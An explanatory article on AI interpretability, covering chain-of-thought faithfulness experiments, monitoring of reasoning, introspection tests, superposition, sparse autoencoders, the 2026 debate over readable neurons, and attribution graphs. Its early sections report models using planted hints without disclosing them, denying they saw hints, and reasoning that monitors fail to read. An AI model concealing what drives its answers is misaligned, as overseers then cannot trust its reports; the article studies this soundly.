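Young's rates for newer models are mostly higher. They range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicts its rate. But this doesn't establish that models have become more faithful since 2025, because results for the same model vary almost as much between experiments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's, while Chua and Evans (2025) measured 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* To explain his higher rate, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge accepted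 more kinds of acknowledgement, and that the model may have been updated.

The choice of judge alone can greatly change the result. For Qwen3.5-27B, Young's main judge gave a rate of 68.3%, while a procedure that started with a keyword search gave 98.9%. A keyword search would accept "a professor suggests D, but I'll check", even if the model only pretended to check and based its answer on the professor's opinion. Comparisons within one experiment are safer. Chua and Evans gave the same test to DeepSeek-R1 and a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, and found rates of 59% and 7%.

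The acknowledgment rate also depends on the type of hint. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Models also mentioned the hint more often in their chains of thought than in their final replies, about 87.5% against 28.6% by a rough keyword count. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though replies to multiple-choice questions may just be too short to include reasons. In either case, a user who sees only the reply learns much less than one who can read the chain of thought.

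In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment closer to how people use AI assistants. They asked 15 models, including several from 2026, contested questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and included signs of the user's opinion. These signs were either in the user's message or in material the model received through a tool, such as a search of the user's emails. They were either a plain summary of the opinion or raw material from which the model had to infer it. For the answers that agreed with the user, Gema and colleagues counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's opinion.

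All 15 models recorded the user's opinion less often when it came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between message and tool was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. In some cases the opinion may have gone unrecorded because it didn't affect the answer, since each question had only two sides and an answer could agree with the user by chance. Between 43% and 58% of the answers agreed, depending on the condition. Even so, the results suggest that questions with an obvious hint in the user's message overstate how often an assistant that reads someone's files would disclose what influenced it.

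### What a missing hint proves

Some researchers think the hint experiment makes models' reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might make a model consider option D first, and the model might then find an argument for D that does determine its answer. The written argument would be accurate, and would omit only why the model considered D first.

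Omitting the hint would be a smaller fault than inventing a reason, but the explanation would still fail the prediction test. Someone who read only the argument would expect the model to choose D even without the hint, when in fact it chose B. Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to include every important cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation, and a hint that changes the answer is clearly an important cause.

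Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on contradictory pairs of ordinary questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. A model may answer "yes" to both, with a plausible argument each time. A reader who sees only one argument has no reason to be suspicious. Reasoning models did better but were not entirely faithful.

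*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found a different shortcoming by changing details of the prompt and checking whether the model's behaviour changed. In some cases, the chain of thought gave no false cause, but a reader still could not have predicted the model's action from it.

Sometimes the written steps are wrong but the answer is right. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. A model may write that the third side is 16 cm, then use the correct length of 13 cm a few lines later and arrive at a perimeter of 30 cm. Someone who followed the written steps would get 33 cm. The model must have obtained the 13 in a way the text doesn't show.

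### Tasks that need written reasoning

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps a model can perform before producing a token. The model can get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which the next forward pass can read and build on. Most people multiply 3,847 by 926 the same way, by writing down figures as they go. Those figures are part of the calculation, so anyone who reads them learns something about how the person got the answer.

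We have more reason to trust a chain of thought when the model can't solve the problem without writing it, because the text then has to carry information that the answer depends on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by cutting the chain short, or changing "12 × 7 = 84" to "12 × 7 = 94", and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. Young reports that the effect varied widely between tasks, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* adds that larger models seemed to be less faithful. That fits the explanation above, since a larger model can solve more problems without writing anything down.

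*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also inserts errors into the reasoning and relates the effect to task difficulty. Another study, summarised in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, found that the reasoning text influenced the answer more on problems that need more computation and in models trained for reasoning. In other cases, only short parts of a long chain of thought mattered, or none of it did. A model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions as "performative" reasoning.

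A chain of thought is probably more informative about a long proof than about a quick judgement, such as whether an applicant seems reliable. This is a problem for people who contest a decision, because they are more often asking about a judgement.

### Watching the reasoning for signs of trouble

A supervisor may not need a full explanation. To learn whether an AI agent plans to delete files without permission, they only need the plan to show up in its written reasoning. Researchers use the term monitorability for how well a person or program can detect a particular behaviour by reading the reasoning. Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it is not fully faithful. An alarming sentence is a good reason to investigate, but the hint experiments show that finding none is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

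Gema and colleagues used two language models as monitors, with and without access to the chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought detectably helped the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the user's opinion was in the user's own message.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts are alarmed that Astra uses a looped design, in which a network can pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They are less worried about Astra than about other companies, which may take the idea further until most of the reasoning happens in activations and people can no longer read the steps.

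### Can a model detect its own internal states?

A model could give better explanations if it had some access to its own activations and could describe them. Ordinary questions can't show whether it has this access, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of human thinking can produce a convincing description of its own thinking without it. Researchers therefore plant an internal state in the model, much as they plant a hint.

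*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments Anthropic ran in late 2025. The researchers found a pattern of activations that represents a known concept, such as bread, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. They then asked the model whether it noticed anything.

A reply containing the word "bread" doesn't prove that the model noticed the added pattern, because the pattern makes it more likely to write about bread anyway. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore requires the model to report an injected thought and connect it with the right concept. "Yes, I detect bread" doesn't count, because it could describe an object rather than a thought.

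Anthropic found that its models could sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but the researchers call the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Some models also used a record of their earlier intentions to tell their own words from words the researchers had inserted into their replies. This result matters most for explanations given after the fact, because it suggests that a model can use information about how an output arose as well as the output itself.

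*Latent Introspection* (2026) argues that models can detect injected concepts, but that standard questions fail to reveal this ability. When the researchers simply asked a model whether they had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one.

Even passing every trial would show only that a model can detect a single strong concept that someone else put into its activations. To explain why it refused a loan, the model would have to report which of its many ordinary activations led to the refusal.

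### People misreport their reasons too

One objection is that people are no better at explaining themselves. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't observe what caused their own choices. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked whether the position had influenced them, almost all said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations work out a plausible cause from their beliefs about people in general.

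This closely resembles the hint experiment, in which Turpin and colleagues' models also responded to position and gave other reasons. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that reasoning models have even denied seeing a hint while using it. The comparison shows that a false explanation needn't be a lie, and that a system can reason competently without being able to describe how it does so.

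People's reports may be more reliable than models' in some respects. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) asked people and image-reading models for their rule for calling an object red, such as that at least 65% of it must be red, and then compared the rules with their judgements of pictures. People followed their rules, but the models did not. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the most faithful model, often estimated how much of an object was red and then gave an answer that contradicted its rule. This is one narrow task, and following a rule about colours is easier than knowing one's reasons for choosing a career or getting married.

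More importantly, human error doesn't make a model's explanation any more accurate. Where the reasons for a decision matter, institutions don't rely on self-reports from people either. A loan officer who gave the wrong reasons for a refusal would not satisfy American credit rules, even if the mistake was sincere. There is also less excuse for relying on self-reports from models, because researchers can run a model on the same question thousands of times, with and without the suspected cause, whereas nobody can return a shopper to the moment before she saw the stockings.

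### Dividing the reasoning into readable steps

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, doubts that researchers will ever fully interpret what happens inside neural networks. Xataka reports that he said so in October 2024 in a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute. He thinks there are fundamental obstacles, although research may turn up interesting clues. He hopes to divide the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret.

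An ordinary chain of thought only looks like such a division, because the final answer can still draw on anything in the prompt. Young describes work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that splitting questions into subquestions made the reasoning more faithful. If each subquestion is answered by a separate run of the model that is given only that subquestion, a professor's opinion in the original question can't directly influence the answers, though it could still affect which subquestions the model asks.

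Lyu and colleagues, also cited by Young, had a model translate a question into a short computer program, which an ordinary computer then ran. For a loan application, the program might be "refuse if debts exceed half of income". Anyone can check that a refusal follows from that rule, but the program doesn't explain why the model chose half. The method also fails for questions that nobody can turn into a program.

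In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposes making the individual statements more trustworthy by marking training data as either established fact, such as a proven theorem, or only something a person said, such as a tweet. The AI would learn to explain why someone wrote a sentence without assuming it is true. Users could then phrase questions in the form reserved for facts and get the AI's own estimate instead of an imitation of what a person would say.

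## Finding the parts a network computes with

Networks A and B gave the same four answers, but their intermediate units worked differently. So following a decision through a network requires knowing what its internal parts stand for. In the bank's network, a reader could guess that neuron A stood for spare income and neuron B for a heavy debt load. Researchers tried to label the neurons of much larger networks in the same way, and after 2020 many of them came to think it couldn't be done. Since October 2026 they have been arguing about whether they gave up too early.

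### A neuron that responds to cats and cars

The usual way to label a neuron is to run the network on many inputs and see which ones produce the highest activations. If a neuron in an image classifier is highly active on photographs of dogs and on nothing else, it probably represents dogs. In 2020, a team led by Chris Olah applied this method to InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. Some neurons in such networks detect simple features, such as curves. But Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one neuron deep inside the network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

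Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as cars and cats. The activation of such a neuron is hard to use in an explanation. If it is high when the classifier labels a photograph "taxi", the neuron may have detected the car or a cat sitting on the bonnet, and the activation could be the same in both cases.

### Three features on two neurons

The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. Suppose that a network has only two neurons in a layer but must keep track of three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions ducks and whether it contains computer code. It can give each feature a direction in the plane formed by the two activations, with 120° between them (activations may be negative in this example):

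French = (1, 0)

ducks = (−0.5, 0.87)

code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. A French text with no ducks or code has activations of (1, 0), so the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct answer of 1, 0, 0.

A French text about ducks has activations of (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two directions. The readings are now 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and ReLU changes the −1 to 0. The network still detects both features, but at half strength. If a text has all three features, the directions cancel out and the network detects none of them.

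This trade-off is worthwhile if the features are rare. If each of the three features occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about one text in 3,400 contains two or more of them. If each occurs in 50% of texts, that rises to one text in two.

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first has an activation of −0.5 for both ducks and code, so nobody could label it by looking at it alone. The two neurons together still represent every feature cleanly, as long as only one feature is present.

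Astral Codex Ten describes a version with five concepts on two neurons, in which "dog" and "heart" together might come out as "apple". With five directions 72° apart, a single active feature gives a reading of 1 for itself and 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, so the next layer has to subtract 0.31 before the cut-off. If two features are active and a third lies between them, the readings are 0.19 for each active feature and 0.62 for the absent one, so only the absent feature remains after the subtraction and the cut-off.

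Olah's team introduced the idea of superposition in 2020, and researchers at Anthropic developed it in 2022 using small artificial networks. Later studies of real language models found clear cases of superposition, but also neurons with a single meaning, so it remained uncertain how much of a large network used superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that mostly don't line up with single neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that they train for this purpose on the activations of the first. It takes the activations x of one layer, computes a strength for every feature in a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

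f = ReLU(W × x + b)

x̂ = D × f + c

Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with a length of 1, and f lists how strongly each feature is active. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy the activations perfectly and leave the features as mixed as before. The penalty usually makes a single "French" feature the lowest-loss way to rebuild the activations of a French text. Researchers then label each feature as they would a neuron, by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

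In 2023, Anthropic tried the method on a small one-layer language model, and a rater scored neurons and features from 0 to 14. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A year later, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *i am the golden gate bridge* that Anthropic again found neurons harder to interpret than features, and that more computing power reduced the reconstruction error.

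### What the autoencoder misses

More computing power has not removed the error, and the objective guarantees some. Take a feature whose true strength is 1 and let λ be 0.2. If the autoencoder assigns it a strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2 × f. This is lowest at f = 0.9, so a tenth of the activation is lost even when the autoencoder has found exactly the right feature. Very rare features may also be missing from the dictionary.

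Researchers can measure the loss by running the original model with the rebuilt activations in place of its own. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. An explanation based on those features would therefore leave out a good part of what GPT-4 computed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists high reconstruction errors among the method's unsolved problems. Olah, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, has warned that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

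The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A French text about ducks has activations of (0.5, 0.87). With the three directions above, an exact reconstruction needs "French" at 1 and "ducks" at 1, a total strength of 2. But (0.5, 0.87) is also a direction with a length of 1, so if the dictionary has room for a fourth entry, "French text about ducks" can become one feature with a strength of 1, at half the penalty. Both reconstructions are exact, but neither is the network's own list of features. Similarly, in Anthropic's small model, one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, became three when the researchers enlarged the dictionary.

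Some features look as mixed as the neurons they were meant to replace. Willison (2024) used OpenAI's tool for browsing its features and found one that seemed to cover divine approval, patients telling doctors what medicines they take, and reports to the Admiralty.

The most worrying result is that sparse autoencoders trained on untrained language models, whose parameters were still random, produced features that scored well on the usual measures. One possible reason is that text already contains many overlapping features and a random network largely preserves them. Some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a high average score doesn't show that a particular autoencoder has found any of these. The autoencoder may have described the text instead of the model, much as a saliency map can outline a bird without depending on what the classifier learned.

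### Labelling parts by machine

Nobody can label millions of neurons or features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys these methods. In a 2023 OpenAI project, GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. A second run applied the prediction test to that one neuron instead of a whole model. GPT-4 saw only the description and new passages, and guessed the neuron's activations. The closer the guesses were to the real values, the better the description was judged to be.

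Using this method, OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% (about 5,200) of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A neuron may score low either because it has no simple description or because GPT-4 failed to find one. Later labelling programs draft many descriptions for each neuron and keep the best one, which costs about 5 cents per neuron, or about $14,000 for all of GPT-2 XL.

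These descriptions mostly cover what makes a neuron active, rather than the effect it has when active. The neuron's activation multiplies a fixed list of numbers, and the network adds the result to what it passes on. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active on a prompt about password cracking and on one about who wrote the Gospels. On both prompts, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, in the first for the password tool John the Ripper and in the second for the evangelist. Someone who looked only at the prompts would call the neuron polysemantic, and its automated description doesn't mention John.

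### The V-shape and the case against superposition

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. Cammarata had helped to find the cat-and-car neuron in 2020 and to start OpenAI's labelling project. He now works at Goodfire, a company worth $1.25 billion in February 2026, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in networks being readable.

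He begins with the famous neuron. He looked again at the images that activated it, asked what single thing they might have in common, and saw a V-shape, which fits both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he told MIT Technology Review this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

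The pool table and the train are better evidence for the V-shape explanation than the cat and the car, because it is easy to find something that two things have in common after the fact. V-shapes would lead us to expect the two new examples, unlike the description "cats and cars". It is less clear how a V-shape accounts for the cat legs in the original report. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V-shape is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim than that the neuron detects only V-shapes.

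Cammarata calls the more general pattern "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron builds on what it already detects to detect something new, then builds on that in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The training history shows how "iy" led to "do it yourself", but someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the network had stored two unrelated things together.

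Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about small networks. Under superposition, networks store unrelated features together when they run out of neurons, so smaller networks should have more arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all were readable. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had a separate neuron for each kind. He also blames the original network's design for much of its reputation for being hard to interpret. In 2020, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. After he added later improvements to the design, without changing the size or the training data, he judged 99–100% of them interpretable.

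This is his best evidence because it compares networks that differ in one respect at a time. But it covers one family of image classifiers, and he did the judging. He also points out that the 2020 work showed only one circuit in which a network seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He adds that no later part of the network reads this combination back out and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second example. That weakens the original case for superposition in image models but doesn't rule it out elsewhere.

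In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

### Why the percentages don't compare

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL. In a random sample of 500 neurons, Hindustan Times reports, he now reckons that about 70% have just one main meaning. Set beside the 1.7% of 2023, these figures look like a leap in understanding, but they count different things:

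| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, 307,200 neurons | Neurons that OpenAI's automated method could interpret |
| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, 500 neurons | Neurons judged to have one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B, preliminary audit | Poles judged to have one main job, often with related offshoots |

The two GPT-2 XL figures concern the same network, which hasn't changed since 2023, so the difference between them must come from better tools and a different standard. The small sample can't explain it, since chance could move a result of 70% from 500 neurons by only about 4 percentage points either way. No published figure separates the effect of the tools from that of the standard. A neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description predicts its activations poorly, for instance because the description leaves out how active the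 neuron will be. Such a neuron would meet the 2026 standard but might have failed the 2023 one.

The 90% figure comes from a newer model and counts a different unit. In the bank's network, the cut-off at zero prevented negative activations. A neuron in a Qwen model multiplies two numbers, a gate that works roughly like ReLU and a second number that can have either sign. With a gate input of 3 and a second number of 2, the activation is about 5.7, and with −2 it is about −5.7. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole. A neuron that is positive for legal contracts and negative for recipes would count as two clean poles, though many people would call it a neuron with two meanings. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

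Cammarata says the number also depends on other choices, such as how weak an activation to count. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines, and someone has to decide whether that is still one job. He says he would have preferred not to give a single score, but gave one because early readers of the essay wanted a rough number. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the debate, calls the essay good work that is overstated in some ways, and says nobody has shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%.

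### The technical paper

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), the more detailed companion paper promised in the essay, appeared on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it tests the general thesis but not the 90% figure for Qwen3-32B.

Tigges and colleagues' first finding is that most activations hardly matter to the model's predictions. The model is a mixture of experts, so its neurons are divided into groups, and a component called a router picks a few groups for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups to zero on every forward pass, the model's error in predicting text rose by 2.9%. If the error had started at 2 on the usual scale, that rise would have lowered the typical probability the model gave the right token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

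They then sorted the strong activations by role, tracing which earlier neurons had caused each one and which later neurons used it. Most neurons had either one role or one that far outweighed the rest. But they write that some are genuinely polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. This test is fairly easy, since random text is rarely related to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that perfect guesses would have repaired.

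The agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This would probably not be possible using a description based only on something that often appears alongside the neuron's real subject. But someone could write such a text for the Colorado neuron knowing only that it responds to Colorado, and not that it also responds to tornadoes.

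Other groups have come to similar views of neurons, in some cases earlier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of parts as the features of sparse autoencoders, which removes one reason for training a second network. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those represented concepts related to the fact.

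### What Nanda and others dispute

Some OpenAI employees greeted the essay as a historic discovery. Specialists were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic.

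This is partly a disagreement about words. There is no correct answer to whether "iy" and "do it yourself" are one meaning or two, and Tigges and colleagues avoid the question by asking what a neuron does in the network. A neuron with two known roles may be good enough to explain a decision, because the rest of the input usually shows which role applies.

Nanda's other objection, Hindustan Times reports, doesn't depend on definitions: researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might also be part of a plan to take over the world whenever a neuron for socks is active at the same time. A list of labelled neurons couldn't rule this out, because the meaning would lie in how the neurons combine.

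The weak activations raise the same worry about completeness. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading one neuron label a second without breaks would take more than three days for a single token in the largest model. That is far less than the 2,000 years it would take to check every operation of a 32-billion-parameter model, but few people would accept a list that long as an explanation.

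The group also questions how far the result for Goodfire's model applies to other models. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active group of neurons untouched. If those neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router sent them only certain tokens, though the group hasn't yet checked this in the model Goodfire used. The group plans to test Cammarata's 90% figure in a separate labelling study.

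It is also unsettled whether the single neuron is the best unit. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its most important principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The components explained more of the network's behavior, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so this result may reflect the design faults that Cammarata describes. But *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) studied modern language models and found that groups of neurons that are active together were better than sparse autoencoders at changing a model's output in an intended way.

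Goodfire also studies parts that are spread across several neurons. Its *the world inside neural networks* describes evidence that language models represent the months of the year as points on a loop. Suppose two neurons encode a month's position on a circle, with January at (1, 0) and each month 30° after the last. The first neuron then has an activation of 0.5 for both March and November, so on its own it looks like an odd mixture of two months. Together, the two neurons identify the exact month. The mixture in the first neuron results from the shape of the circle rather than a shortage of neurons.

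All of these tests also depend on the texts that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong user called testingthewaters says researchers took up this field to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. Ordinary text contains few such situations. If a neuron has a second role that appears only in them, its label could pass every test on ordinary text and still be wrong in those situations.

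## Following one decision through the network

Even if every part of a network were labeled correctly, explaining a particular answer would still require knowing which parts were active and how they affected one another. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to map these influences with attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single output token. It shows which features the prompt's tokens activated, which later features those activated or suppressed, and how this changed the output token's score.

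### Building an attribution graph

A language model has two main kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neuron layers process the information at each token. Both add their results to a running list of numbers for that token, which later layers take as input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) began by training a more readable substitute for the neuron layers, because they thought single neurons mixed too many concepts to label.

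The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, it takes the input of a neuron layer and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer. Its prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) × a(k), for all layers k up to ℓ

Here a(k) lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) holds what each of them contributes to layer ℓ. Because a feature can contribute to many later layers, the graph needs fewer steps. On a prompt about capitals, a transcoder without this ability produced a chain of seven features that all meant "Copenhagen". The cross-layer version merged them, although the model itself may well perform the repeated steps.

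The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a small test model with 18 layers, the error was 11.5%. Ameisen and colleagues ran the small model with the transcoder in place of its neurons, on prompts where the original model was right but not very confident. Even with the lower error, it chose the same next token as the original only half the time, because errors in one layer distort the input to the next.

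The researchers therefore make a corrected substitute for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns and measure how far each neuron layer's output differs from the transcoder's prediction. In the substitute, they hold the attention patterns fixed at their recorded values and add the differences back as "error nodes". These corrections force the substitute to give exactly the same output as the model on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two work the same way.

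With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum, and each term of the sum becomes an arrow in the graph:

influence of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2 from a Texas feature (an activation of 4 multiplied by a weight of 0.5), 1.2 from a feature for capitals and −0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 2.9, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold.

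Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program has to prune them. It ignores the signs and converts the arrows into each feature into shares. In the example, these are 57% for Texas, 34% for capitals and 9% for the error. If a Dallas feature supplies 80% of the Texas feature's input, its influence on the Austin feature along this path is 0.8 × 57%, or about 46%. With all the shares in a table A, the total over paths of every length is

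A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The program deletes the parts with little total influence on the output. This usually removes nine in ten nodes and lowers the graph's completeness by about 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features by hand and group those that play the same role on this prompt. For example, in a prompt that asked for an acronym, they grouped three features for the word "digital" because only the letter D mattered.

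So far the graph describes only the substitute, so the last step is to test it on the original model. Researchers suppress a group of features in that model and check whether later features and the output change as the arrows imply. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

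### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". We can't tell from the output alone whether the model had memorised a similar sentence or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

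The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "say a capital" to promote "Austin". There was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skipped the state. The interventions showed that the two-step route mattered:

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
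| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's completions are no longer capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

Lindsey and colleagues took the replacement California features from a prompt about Oakland. This swap is the most convincing of these tests because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin gives no reason to expect Sacramento. The results also provide two contrastive explanations. The model said "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" because of the Texas features, and "Austin" rather than a word that isn't a capital because of the features for capitals.

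### How the model adds 36 and 59

Schoolchildren add 36 and 59 from right to left: 6 + 9 is 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 in a single forward pass by a different method. In simplified form, its graph has two parallel paths:

about 36 + about 60 → the sum is near 92

ends in 6 + ends in 9 → the sum ends in 5

The estimate alone would leave several candidates, as would the last digit (5, 15, 25 and so on). Together they give 95, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5. The estimate can therefore be off by a few units without changing the result. The full graph also has a path of intermediate precision.

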